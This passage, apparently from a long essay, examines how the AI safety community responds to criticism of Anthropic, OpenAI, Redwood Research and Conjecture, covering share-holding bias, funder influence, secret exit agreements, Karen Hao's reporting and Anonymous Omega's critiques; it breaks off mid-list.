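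Another Anthropic employee in the same discussion made a stronger claim, that their shares barely affected their judgment. This employee had made a legally binding pledge to donate half of the shares, and could not recall ever thinking about the share price when arguing inside the company for something expensive. Friends and surroundings seemed to them a much bigger influence, and they guessed that living in Berkeley or San Francisco affects how someone thinks about these questions at least ten times as much as owning shares does.

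Another participant objected that people don't notice everything that affects their choices, and Kunda's work on motivated reasoning supports this. The employee conceded that outsiders had no reason to take their word for it. But the comparison with friendship may well be right. Karnofsky reasoned similarly in a discussion of *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, his account of leaving Open Philanthropy for a think tank in 2024. His wife was not planning to sell all her shares, and he thought selling them would make little difference, because nobody married to a company's president can claim to be impartial about it. One reader of the Carlsmith thread instead argued that if social pressure is the larger bias, people should refuse the shares and also plan how to deal with the pressure.

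None of this shows that Anthropic's defenders are wrong. A person with shares in a company can be right about it, and may have bought or kept them because they already thought well of it. But their financial interest affects how much someone who can't check the facts should rely on their word. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that Anthropic broke a promise, and asks an employee who holds shares. The employee would deny it 90% of the time if Anthropic had kept the promise and 60% of the time if it had broken it, and would otherwise say it was broken. A denial should lower the reader's estimate only to 31%, while an admission should raise it to 73%. The denial is still weak evidence in the company's favor, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a sign of guilt.

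Carlsmith's post is partly an admission of this kind. He wrote that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. His former employer and his future one both saw the post before he published it. Evidently, employees can criticize Anthropic harshly in public, at least if they are well known and negotiated the terms in advance.

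### Grants and careers

Whether grantmakers punish critics is harder to establish, because rejected applicants rarely learn the real reason. The most detailed accusation comes from Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong. In a thread there, he argued that Open Philanthropy avoided anyone who might embarrass Moskovitz, that it never stated such limits openly, and that people who failed to infer them got less money. He thought Open Philanthropy had become less concerned about criticism of OpenAI after the failed attempt to fire Altman ruined relations between the two organizations. In his view, it was still slightly risky to tell Anthropic that it was harming the world or should stop, and safer to mix criticism with praise.

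Habryka labeled his comments as partly speculation. He also had a grievance, since he said Lightcone was among the groups that could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money, but that left him freer to speak than a current grantee. A small part of his complaint was about protecting Anthropic, and most of it concerned party politics and the donor's reputation. He noted that some people he had counted as cut off were choosing not to take the money.

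A second participant, who was more tolerant of political caution than Habryka, reported seeing Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain people who wanted to explain AI risk bluntly to policymakers. The participant thought this had become less common and credited the funder with helping to build the field. Another reader said Open Philanthropy left out many good researchers simply because it had only two people making technical safety grants.

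Holly Elmore directs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI. She accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests". That is possible, but a funder who thought protests were ineffective would make the same decision. A fair test of her claim would compare applicants who have similar records and plans but talk differently about Anthropic. Nobody has published such a comparison.

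The funders have replied to some of this. In 2024, Moskovitz wrote on the EA Forum that concern for reputation was only part of why he had withdrawn from some areas, since supporting them also took attention and energy. In a later post calling for more AI safety funders, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it held a large share of the field's money and asked others to correct its blind spots. Neither reply addresses the claim that criticizing Anthropic costs grantees money. If that claim is true, the concentration of funding makes it more worrying, because a group that loses its largest funder may be unable to find another.

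Employers can discourage criticism too, and many AI safety jobs are at the companies that most need watching. In July 2024, Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong, argued that the career advice charity 80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from its job board, which many people entering AI safety use. He thought that OpenAI had forfeited trust by how it treated departing staff and its own safety team, and that a reputable charity should not send it newcomers.

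Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, agreed with part of this criticism. He wrote that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to preventing a catastrophe. But he did not regard a listing as an endorsement, and he thought that people in some jobs at a bad company could still do a lot of good. After the news about OpenAI that spring, the board had already limited its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work.

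In this dispute, a community organization responded to criticism of an ally, though it did much less than Arnold wanted. The dispute also shows why someone hoping for one of those jobs might stay out of such an argument. Arnold was not looking for work at OpenAI. A student who was could have agreed with him completely but kept quiet, and readers of the thread would not know.

The restrictions become more explicit once people take a job at a lab. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed to get its approval for public writing about his work there. He may write freely about anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informed of his plans. Few new employees are well enough known to ask for such terms. Carlsmith thought the terms were good but also expected some informal pressure. He wrote that if he could no longer publish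 what he wanted, he would see that as a strong reason to leave.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Contracts are the only deterrent to criticism in this section backed by documentary proof. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it and not to reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, had refused to sign, believing he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth.

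Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. The signature made his ignorance much harder to believe, though it doesn't prove he had read the clause. Within days, OpenAI dropped the terms and told most former employees that it was releasing them from their promises.

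Several safety researchers had left OpenAI without a public complaint, and an outsider could reasonably have found that mildly reassuring. Once people knew that OpenAI had been demanding silence, and secrecy about the agreements themselves, they could infer almost nothing from a quiet departure. The secrecy harmed even the former employees who had signed nothing and were happy with the company, since nobody could tell them apart from those who had signed.

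### Anthropic's concealed agreements

About six weeks later, in early July, Habryka wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had done something similar. He said he was confident, based on private information, that it had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticize the company or mention the promise. He did not accuse Anthropic of threatening to take away vested equity.

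Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied in the thread that the company had never tied such promises to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He wrote that Anthropic had since recognized that this conflicted with its mission, and had been removing the terms since June 1. He said that people who had signed were free to disclose that they had, and that Anthropic would not enforce the promises against anyone who raised safety concerns. He added that Anthropic regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point".

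Habryka objected to McCandlish's use of the word "unclear". The agreements he knew about explicitly forbade people to mention them, and he wrote that the wording looked to him like a straightforward lie. A former employee then confirmed having signed an agreement that was unambiguous on this point, but suspected that McCandlish hadn't known about it. Anthropic replied that it wasn't denying having offered confidential agreements, and that everyone was now free to discuss theirs. Habryka still wanted the company to say plainly that it had offered them. Anthropic later released the former employee from the whole promise, including the parts unrelated to safety.

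Carlsmith had a reason not to criticize the company, since he was about to join it, but he wrote that he thought the secret agreements were bad and that McCandlish's comment gave a misleading picture. He noted that McCandlish had since clarified the comment.

The best defense came from a startup founder, who argued that both clauses were boilerplate. The two severance templates the founder had received, one from an investor and one from a law firm, contained both. Companies want to avoid public fights with people they have dismissed, and they keep terms confidential so that the next person can't demand the same deal. An employee who refused to sign would lose perhaps a few weeks' or months' extra pay. The founder had also asked Claude, which estimated that 70 to 80% of startups would have a similar ban on criticism. (Anthropic makes Claude, and the figure was a guess in any case.)

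If the clauses were boilerplate, Anthropic's leaders probably didn't set out to silence anyone. But the clauses would have limited what outsiders could learn just as much, and McCandlish had agreed that they conflicted with the company's mission. Another reader wrote that it would be somewhat less bad if a lawyer had added the terms unprompted and nobody objected, and quite bad if the leadership had asked for them or insisted on keeping them when a departing employee wanted them removed. No one in the exchange established which had happened.

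| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of refusing to sign | Possible loss of equity already earned | Loss of severance pay |
| Secrecy | Signers could not reveal the agreement | At least some signers could not reveal the agreement |
| Who made it public | A reporter, with documents | A member of the community, from private information |
| First explanation | Altman had not known about the equity provision | Some agreements had been unclear about secrecy |

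Readers criticized Anthropic less harshly, which was partly justified. Threatening to take most of a family's wealth is far more coercive than withholding a bonus, and Anthropic's terms probably applied to a smaller share of the people who left. When Habryka assumed that every former employee had faced them, another user replied that companies usually offer severance only to people they dismiss, and that one person who left Anthropic in mid-2023 had reported not getting such an agreement. Habryka accepted the correction.

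Readers also gave Anthropic the benefit of the doubt about its motives, which few of them had done for OpenAI. They suggested that McCandlish was confused, that legal changes take time, and that the release of one former employee was a good sign. They may have trusted OpenAI less to begin with because it had more recent scandals. But the difference in stakes can't excuse the secrecy, which was much the same in both cases and which Habryka kept raising.

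The thread is poor evidence that the community unites to defend Anthropic. Habryka, who runs the community's main website, had publicly accused an Anthropic founder of lying, and other readers pressed the company on points McCandlish's reply had not addressed. One asked why Anthropic hadn't disclosed its own agreements when the OpenAI story broke. By McCandlish's account, Anthropic began removing the terms two weeks after Piper's first article, but it announced this only after Habryka had made his accusation.

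## Judging the critic before the claims: OpenAI and the 2020 MIT Technology Review investigation

In February 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT made OpenAI famous, MIT Technology Review published Karen Hao's long investigation of the company, *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (2020). It began by describing a yearly vote among OpenAI's employees on when artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the reasoning powers of a human mind, would arrive. Half bet that it would arrive within 15 years. Hao had spent three days at the office and conducted nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators, friends and other experts. Many of the current and former employees insisted on anonymity because they had no permission to speak or feared retaliation.

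Hao concluded that OpenAI's conduct behind closed doors did not match its public statements, and that competition and the need for money had worn away its founding ideals. She made five main claims:

- OpenAI had become secretive. It had started out promising to share its research, code and patents. By 2020, according to *OpenAI Under Fire*, a summary by the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, it was keeping some projects quiet, making employees sign nondisclosure agreements and forbidding them to talk to the press.
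- It worked hard on its image. Hao quoted an internal document that advised OpenAI to treat machine learning researchers as an audience to win over, and to antagonize them only on purpose.
- The need for money was changing it. In early 2019 it set up a for-profit arm whose investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. A few months later it took $1 billion from Microsoft.
- It exaggerated. Critics accused it of overstating its results and of overdramatizing GPT-2, a text generator, by withholding the code in case someone misused it.
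- It demanded loyalty. TNW's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) picked out Hao's report that employees' pay depended on how well they followed OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles from 2018. Hao also described employees who worked long hours and treated their research as an identity.

The claims about money were already public, so anyone could check them. The claims about secrecy and image depended on internal documents and people Hao did not name, and the charge of exaggeration was largely other researchers' opinion. Inverse's *OpenAI's idealism was no match for capitalism* also noted that Hao criticized the company's lack of diversity.

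The article made at least one real disclosure, that OpenAI had a secret project to train a single system on images, text and other data with enormous computing power. OpenAI's leaders thought this was the most promising route to AGI, and they had kept interns out of the meeting where the project was announced.

Hao was milder about OpenAI's purpose. TNW pointed out that she did not dismiss its humanitarian mission, and Inverse called her report "somewhat positive".

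### Readers who had wanted more secrecy

Many people in the AI safety community had worried that OpenAI would be too open. The founders wanted to spread powerful AI widely so that no single company would control it. In December 2015, days after the launch, Scott Alexander objected on his blog that if a careful developer and a careless one had the same code, the careless one would probably finish first, because they wouldn't stop to make the system safe. In 2017 Hoffman, who had also criticized Open Philanthropy's grant, argued that if anything people did now could reduce the risk from superintelligent AI, then OpenAI was making humanity less safe.

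OpenAI's leaders knew about this objection. In January 2016 someone sent Alexander's essay to Musk. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, answered it in an email to the other founders. He wrote that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI. He said "open" meant that everyone should benefit from the technology, and that it was fine not to share the science, although sharing everything would help with recruitment for a while. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, during its legal fight with Musk.

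So a reader who thought it dangerous to publish AI research could take Hao's main charge as good news about OpenAI. This is an honest disagreement about values, and it probably explains some of the irritation with her article. But it doesn't address her complaint that people still believed in an openness OpenAI had abandoned. The company's best defense was that its charter had warned that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, though few people outside the field had read the charter.

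The community could also be generous to someone who disagreed with OpenAI about openness. In 2019 Connor Leahy, then a student and later a co-founder of Conjecture, tried to copy GPT-2 and planned to release the result. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a LessWrong post about the episode, described his disagreement with OpenAI's policy staff as strong and carefully considered. Leahy had opened his own explanation by saying he might be wrong about anything in it and asking for arguments against it. He eventually decided not to release the model. Hao did not ask her readers to change her mind. The experiments by Hornsey and colleagues suggest that this difference matters, because people listen to a critic they think means well. Leahy was also easier to like because he came round to OpenAI's position.

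### Ten comments

Soon after Hao's article appeared, someone started an EA Forum thread titled *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*. It drew ten comments, and none of the commenters said they worked for OpenAI.

One commenter linked to and agreed with tweets by Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield, who worked at research centers on catastrophic risk in Oxford and Cambridge. The commenter also thought Rao Kambhampati, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, had put it well when he said that the article had the tone of a hit piece but no actual hit. Kambhampati had criticized OpenAI in the past, so loyalty doesn't explain his opinion. But the commenter repeated a judgment about tone and did not go through any of the article's claims.

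Another reader objected that people should approach outside criticism with an open mind and engage with its strong points, which most of the responses so far had failed to do. This reader agreed that the article was more accusing in tone than in content, then restated two of its criticisms more clearly than Hao's detractors had:

1. Whatever one thinks about sharing research, people will expect a company called OpenAI to share its work, and most of them won't know that the charter says otherwise.
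2. OpenAI's announcements often read like hype. The reader supported the decision to hold back GPT-2 at first, but thought OpenAI had presented it as too powerful to release and had lost researchers' trust. The announcement of Microsoft's investment promised a platform "which will scale to AGI", without so much as a "we hope".

This is a good example of someone separating a claim from the way it was presented. It also drew a substantive answer from another participant, who pointed out that people make the same complaint about DeepMind, IBM's claims for Watson in health care, and companies that promise self-driving cars, but added that this didn't make the complaint untrue of OpenAI.

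The most hostile comment said that Hao seemed to have decided to stab OpenAI in the back, had found no weak points and had tried her best anyway. It concluded that the only response needed was "don't trust Karen Hao in the future".

Someone replied that an editor might have changed the headline and tone, and that such articles are a common risk of talking to the media, so it made little sense to single out the writer. A third person wanted to hold both Hao and the magazine accountable for "hostile journalism". The commenter who had defended Hao warned that this could look like an attack on her, and that for every thousand reasonable people online, there might be one with a much more extreme idea of accountability. The commenter added, as a less noble reason for restraint, that upsetting journalists would be bad for the community.

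The person who had called for accountability admitted to having been unclear and frustrated, but defended the idea. They argued that a public warning about an uncharitable writer would alert others and change journalists' incentives, because people would be less willing to invite such a writer or share information.

One of the last two comments linked to a discussion on Facebook. The other called parts of OpenAI's culture "deeply worrying", while allowing that Hao might have exaggerated. Its writer thought that people who treat their work as an identity tend to burn out, and that effective altruists were especially prone to this. The writer was also puzzled by a passage that made a documentary sound like an attempt to show off to DeepMind.

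Five of the ten comments were about Hao, her editors or how to treat journalists, and only three discussed what she had reported. Nobody identified a false statement. The thread did badly at addressing the claims rather than the critic, though a few people wrote most of the comments about Hao and one of them was defending her.

The results of the other tests are less clear. The comparison with DeepMind and IBM was an attempt to apply one standard to everybody. Two people made specific concessions, and the rest conceded nothing about OpenAI. The thread ended too soon for anyone to change their mind about the company. The forum had no agreement votes in 2020, so nobody can tell how many readers who didn't comment agreed with the commenter who told people not to trust Hao.

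*The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world* is a discussion of the same article on Tildes, a small general-interest forum. It gives some idea of how readers with no loyalty to OpenAI reacted. One person said the article told an important story and fitted their suspicion that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 partly for publicity. Another found little new in it and described OpenAI as rich, ambitious, "a little culty" and unsure what it was doing. So OpenAI's friends weren't the only people to complain that the article contained no revelation. Nobody on Tildes proposed distrusting or punishing Hao, but two people are too few to generalize from.

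The plan to give uncharitable journalists less access would have made outsiders worse informed, whether or not Hao deserved to lose access. Suppose ten reporters visit a lab and four of them, all accurate, write something critical. If the lab then invites back only the other six, the next round of coverage will be entirely favorable, even though nothing at the lab has changed. A sensible reader who knew about the policy would stop giving much weight to friendly articles.

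### What later came out

In *Empire of AI*, her 2025 book about OpenAI, Hao writes that the company did refuse to speak to her, for three years. She also obtained an email that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sent to his staff after the 2020 article. He agreed it was fair to criticize the difference between how people saw OpenAI and how it really was, but he proposed to address this through the company's messaging. He was most troubled that someone had leaked internal documents. By this account, Altman privately conceded a point that several of OpenAI's defenders on the forum would not consider.

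Hao was right about secrecy, and OpenAI later became far more secretive than she described. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, citing competition and safety as reasons. Sutskever's email suggests that Hao was too kind. She wrote that OpenAI's ideals eroded over time, but within a month of its launch he was already planning for it to share less.

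OpenAI has more or less confirmed what Hao reported about money but disagrees about what it means. It has said it realized in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars. In comments to a US government agency, OpenAI explained that it released GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, through a paid service in 2020 because the income would support its research, safety and policy work, and because it could cut off people who misused the model. Hao would call this erosion, while OpenAI would say it could not pursue its mission without the money. OpenAI has since reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit's control. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for stronger nonprofit control, still saw signs that the nonprofit's oversight was not independent enough.

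The charge of hype has held up worst. Researchers doubted that OpenAI could get much further by enlarging existing methods, and they were wrong. Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that when the GPT-3 paper came out in May 2020, most people dismissed it as a colossal waste of computing power for small gains. The Tildes reader who suspected that GPT-2 was just a very large version of existing techniques was right, but building very large versions turned out to be how to make progress. Some evidence does support the critics. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019 and reported no strong evidence of misuse, and the announcement that Microsoft's platform "will scale to AGI" expressed far more certainty than anyone could justify in 2019.

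Hao was right about OpenAI's concern with its image, but the point is weak. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that OpenAI's public relations team had doubled in a year, as one would expect of a company that had just become famous. Altman's email is better evidence, because he wanted to correct a false impression through better messaging, without changing the practices behind it.

The exit agreements that became public in 2024 made the claims about loyalty and fear of retaliation much more believable, though they do not prove that Hao's sources faced the same terms in 2019. OpenAI also reportedly tied pay to its charter, which may have been less sinister than it sounds, since the charter also commits the company to benefit everyone.

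Hao's article only partly earned its reputation for foresight. She did not accuse Altman of misleading his board or write that OpenAI was neglecting safety. Other people made those charges years later. According to Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation in April 2026 drew on secret memos by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while he worked at OpenAI. The New Yorker accused Altman of repeatedly putting aside safety commitments he championed in public. Amodei's notes call for some caution because he now runs a competitor.

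Hao has since become harsher. 裴 (2026), in the China Youth Daily profile *AI公司需向善*, reports that she now thinks the mission was a front almost from the start and that OpenAI's stronger motive was to beat Google. The founders' emails support the part about Google. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, posted on LessWrong, shows Altman writing to Musk in May 2015 that AI was almost certainly coming and that it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. But Altman first wondered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, which suggests that his worry was real. The email is slightly weaker evidence of this because Musk was known for the same worry and had money to invest. Hao's 2020 position, that OpenAI had real ideals and was losing them, seems easier to defend than her present one.

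Most of what Hao reported was true, and people could have checked some of it at the time. A reader in February 2020 could reasonably doubt what anonymous sources said about OpenAI's culture. But the for-profit arm and Microsoft's investment were public, so readers could ask what they implied without having to trust Hao.

### From 2020 to 2024

The thread reflects one strand of opinion in a community that never agreed about OpenAI. A few months later, after GPT-3 appeared, LessWrong users debated whether the company was unintentionally making a catastrophe more likely. One argued that models were growing anyway and hardware was getting cheaper, so other companies would build large models without OpenAI. Another answered that nobody else with enough money seemed to believe that larger models would lead to AGI. If so, OpenAI might have brought very large models forward by years. Hao had reported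 that OpenAI was firmly committed to the theory that enlarging and combining existing techniques would lead to AGI, while most researchers were somewhere between that view and its opposite. Her article therefore contained evidence for what later became the community's most serious complaint, but in February the people discussing it mostly argued about her tone.

In 2021 a forum post asked why readers weren't more alarmed about OpenAI. In another discussion that year, LessWrong users considered whether talking publicly about how to restrain the company would backfire. One participant set out two arguments against doing so. The first was that people on a forum didn't understand OpenAI's incentives or plans, so their ideas would be useless to it. The second was that public discussion was risky because many of OpenAI's staff came from the community, and it hurts to learn that a friend is plotting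 against you, especially a misinformed friend. Another participant accepted that the subject could turn into a culture war and wanted people to try unusually hard to avoid that, but not by giving up honest attempts to think in public.

This exchange is among the clearest evidence that personal ties discouraged criticism of OpenAI. The participant who set out the risks explicitly gave friendship as a reason for caution. This isn't necessarily motivated reasoning, since someone could believe every charge against OpenAI and still think private persuasion would work better. But outsiders would have had about as little criticism to read either way.

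In 2022 Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the company in a LessWrong post on common misconceptions about it. He denied that its leaders dismissed existential risk or were unaware of the danger of racing other labs. He also granted that most of its researchers worked on making models more capable, and that most employees had not joined mainly to reduce existential risk from AI. Hilton had an obvious interest in how OpenAI was judged, but he knew the company well and gave readers facts they could use against it. He left the next year, and in May 2024 he revealed that he had signed one of OpenAI's exit agreements when he left, solely to keep his equity. His earlier defense may still have been sincere.

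Some goodwill lasted into 2023. That February, Altman published a plan for AGI, and a commenter on *Sam Altman: "Planning for AGI and beyond"* welcomed it as a useful statement of his views, particularly because it discussed existential risk. The commenter also called such statements "cheap words" and disagreed with some of Altman's beliefs, but sympathized with him for having to reassure several audiences at once.

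By the end of 2024 the community had become more critical of OpenAI. The company's board had fired Altman and taken him back, leading safety researchers had resigned, and news of the exit agreements had set off the dispute over 80,000 Hours' job board. *OpenAI defected, but we can take honest actions*, a LessWrong post, argued that OpenAI had recruited researchers by promising safe AGI, then pushed them out and become a for-profit. According to the post, safety researchers had avoided criticizing the company because they hoped to improve it from inside and didn't want to spoil the goodwill, but that option was now gone.

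A smaller exchange on the EA Forum shows how far the burden of proof could shift. Commenters in the 2020 thread had been suspicious of a reporter with nearly three dozen interviews. In the smaller exchange, someone accused OpenAI of taking contradictory positions on important issues, and a reader replied that this would be damning if true, but that the post had not shown it and needed concrete examples. The author agreed, explaining that they had assumed most readers already accepted the claims.

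The timing only partly supports the idea that loyalty protected OpenAI. If loyalty had protected it, the community should have become more critical after the Amodeis and their colleagues left to start Anthropic, and the community did. But GPT-3, ChatGPT and the exit agreements came in the same few years, and they would have made a fair observer more critical too. The objections of 2015 and 2017 also show that the community was criticizing OpenAI while the ties between them were growing. Loyalty might better explain which criticisms people were ready to hear. They discussed at length the charge that OpenAI was speeding up a dangerous technology, perhaps because it came from their own side, while a reporter's charge that OpenAI misrepresented itself got ten comments.

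### The book and the factor of 1,000

Hao returned to OpenAI in *Empire of AI*, for which she conducted about 300 interviews. In *The True Threat of OpenAI*, a review for The Nation, Deck (2025) described the book's argument that OpenAI wants to become a global force comparable to a colonial power. The book became a bestseller and won the National Book Critics Circle Award for nonfiction. Its chapter on the environmental costs of AI contained a very large mistake.

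In *Empire of AI*, Hao wrote that a data center Google had proposed in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's whole population. In November 2025, Andy Masley published *Empire of AI is wildly misleading*, a blog post about this and other passages. He calculated that the true figure was about 0.22 times the population's use, and that Hao was therefore off by a factor of 4,500.

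Hao (2025) investigated with a Chilean collaborator, confirmed the main error and thanked Masley. A Chilean government document had given the residents' water use in liters when the figures were in cubic meters, each of which is 1,000 liters. Her corrected calculation runs as follows:

- Google told the government that the data center could draw 169 liters a second, or about 5.33 billion liters a year.
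- The roughly 88,000 residents used about 5.10 billion liters in 2019.
- 5.33 divided by 5.10 is about 1.05, so the data center could use slightly more water than the residents.

A quick per-person calculation would have exposed the mistake. The correct total is about 159 liters per person per day, which is plausible for a city. With the wrong units, each resident would have used 0.16 liters a day, less than a glass of water. Hao accepted that she should have made such a check and took full responsibility.

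Hao and Masley still disagree by a factor of almost five, because Masley assumes the data center would use only about a fifth of the water it was allowed to draw. Hao declined to apply a discount, which was reasonable because the data center did not exist, scientists had not agreed on what discount to use, and companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain when it sought a 48% increase for three data centers. But her sentence compares the most the data center could draw with what residents actually used, and many readers will take "could use" as a forecast.

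Masley checked the Cerrillos figure well. He addressed the claim, showed his arithmetic and was right about the units. Undark (2025), in a story first published by WIRED, identified him as the head of an effective altruism organization in Washington. If Hao's admirers suspected his motives for that reason, they would repeat the mistake her critics made in 2020, since anyone can divide the two numbers. Hao publicly conceded a specific error, which few people in the 2020 thread had done.

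The title of Masley's post overstates what he showed. He had read parts of the book, and his complaints about water don't affect the reporting on OpenAI. A mistake about units is a reason to recheck Hao's other numbers, but it is very weak evidence that she misquoted an email. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water* accepted Masley's correction while expressing great respect for Hao's criticism of AI companies.

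Other people have been less careful and have exaggerated the error. In July 2026 the Carnegie Endowment introduced a podcast, Bateman and Masley (2026), by wrongly claiming that a bestselling book had "overestimated AI's water use by one thousand times". Hao's figure for the data center came from Google, and her error was to understate the water use of one district's residents by a factor of 1,000. Her estimate for AI worldwide, 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons a year by 2027, did not change. She corrected only its description, from water that AI would "consume" to water it would "use", since much of what data centers and power plants draw goes back to its source. Someone who had heard only the podcast's version could easily conclude that nothing in the book was reliable, including what it says about OpenAI.

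## Former staff, academics and anonymous researchers as critics

Karen Hao was a reporter with no ties to the AI safety community, and the intergroup sensitivity effect alone might have made readers somewhat less receptive to her. Critics who belonged to the community, or worked close to it, should have had an easier time. Between 2021 and 2023, a former MIRI researcher, two academics who study catastrophic risk and a group of anonymous safety researchers all published long criticisms. Readers paid far more attention to their claims than to Hao's, but what readers believed still depended heavily on who made the claim.

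### Omega on Redwood Research

In March 2023, a group calling itself Anonymous Omega began a series of posts about AI safety organizations with more than $10 million a year in funding, starting with Redwood Research. The group included two technical safety researchers, one senior and one junior, who thought giving their names would be professionally unwise. The group let Redwood read a draft before publishing it.

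Omega wrote that Redwood had few senior machine learning researchers and had dismissed some of the more experienced ones. Buck Shlegeris, then its chief technology officer, had a limited background in the field. Omega partly blamed this inexperience for two abrupt changes of research direction, each of which led to several people losing their jobs. In one abandoned project, Redwood had tried to train a language model so thoroughly that it would never write a passage in which someone got hurt. Omega called the project's failure "wholly unsurprising", because hundreds of researchers had spent almost a decade on similar defenses without success.

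The group also thought Redwood had produced too little for its money. Redwood had received just over $21 million, nearly all of it from Open Philanthropy, but only two of its papers had been accepted at conferences. Omega considered the better one no more impressive than work that two independent researchers or two PhD students had done. Omega suspected personal ties had made the funder too generous. Two of Redwood's leaders had past or present relationships with an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, a board member was married to another grantmaker there, and one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives sat on Redwood's board.

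The last complaint was about how Redwood treated people. Omega had heard of several employees who lost their jobs after a personal crisis or a conflict at work made them temporarily less productive, and of trial periods as long as four months. Some people who used Constellation, a shared office that Redwood ran, said they felt pressure to defer to senior people there, or felt that others saw them as potential partners more than as colleagues.

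Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, replied in the comments. He agreed that Redwood published too little, and called its attempt to grow too quickly its most important error. He added that Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had warned him about this more than once, and that he had been wrong to go ahead. Omega had not mentioned these warnings. They weaken the suspicion that friendship had silenced the funder, although Open Philanthropy still gave Redwood a second $10 million. Thomas denied that his staff had failed to read the earlier research. He also thought that Omega had overlooked Redwood's best work, a method for testing explanations of what happens inside an AI model.

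One reader who knew nothing about Redwood called the reply impressively humble. Others noticed that Thomas had said nothing about the conflicts of interest or the shortage of senior staff. Another asked him whether Redwood had ever fired someone because their productivity dropped after a personal crisis.

Readers corrected several facts, and Omega changed the post. Omega had called Redwood the best-funded nonprofit lab that Open Philanthropy supported, overlooking the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI. One member admitted not knowing that OpenAI had once been a research nonprofit. The group also removed a complaint about flirting after learning that the incident had not happened at Constellation.

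One mistake remained after editing. Omega wrote that Redwood had 3.5 times the funding of CHAI, a safety lab at Berkeley with about $3 million a year, but had not achieved 3.5 times as much. The ratio seems to come from spreading Redwood's full $21 million over two years. But about a third of that money paid for Constellation, and Omega itself told readers to use $14 million for Redwood's own work, which is $7 million a year, or about 2.3 times CHAI's funding. The comparison is rough anyway, since Omega estimated that only about half of CHAI's research staff worked on catastrophic risk.

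Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, objected that Omega's method would make any ambitious research program look bad, because people can always say afterwards that a failed project was bound to fail. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but had been too slow to see that its approach wasn't working. He also wrote that he considered Shlegeris a stronger researcher than most people with PhDs in machine learning. Omega replied that this had changed some of its members' minds about Shlegeris.

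Steinhardt had given them his opinion but hardly any new evidence. They could reasonably rely on it, since he had worked with Redwood and had just criticized how it ran the project. But their response shows how much a respected name can influence people. An anonymous commenter who praised Shlegeris in the same words would probably have changed nobody's mind.

Neel Nanda, one of the independent researchers whom Omega's anonymous post had described as better value than Redwood, called the comparison unfair. He thought that Open Philanthropy had more money than it could easily spend, so a smaller grant to Redwood would not have meant larger grants to others. Steinhardt partly disagreed, because Open Philanthropy had passed over academics whom he thought obviously worth funding. The post led one of Open Philanthropy's grantmakers to admit that he or she should have contacted some of those academics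 sooner.

The complaints about the workplace were much harder to settle. A former employee wrote that they had an awful time at Redwood, mainly for the reasons Omega gave. Someone else learned from an automated email that their contract was ending early, but called it a communication problem after talking to Shlegeris. A woman who worked at METR's predecessor and said she was socially close to Redwood wrote that she had always felt comfortable at Constellation, but that she could be oblivious to things that bothered others. All three may have described their own experience accurately. A moderator posted a notice in the same thread asking readers to wait for corroboration before believing anonymous accounts.

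Later events favor Redwood on the quality of its research. At the end of 2023, it published influential work on AI control, the study of how to use an AI model safely even if the model is trying to do harm. Shlegeris co-wrote it, so Steinhardt seems to have judged him more accurately than Omega did.

### Omega on Conjecture

Omega's second post, *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (June 2023), was about Conjecture and was harsher than the first. Conjecture had raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from venture capitalists, and had grown to at least 22 employees. Omega wrote that all of Conjecture's public research combined would not meet the standard for a workshop paper, which is lower than that for a conference paper. It advised most people to work elsewhere and funders to hold off until Conjecture improved, and it asked the community to consider whether inviting Conjecture to its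 events gave the company undeserved credibility.

Much of the post was about Connor Leahy, the chief executive. Omega's charges against him differed greatly in how far anyone could check them:

- In 2019, Leahy had announced that his copy of OpenAI's GPT-2 was as good as the original. Omega compared their scores on a standard test of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. The largest GPT-2 scored 18.34 and the smallest 29.41, while Leahy's copy scored 43.79. He had publicly admitted his mistakes at the time.
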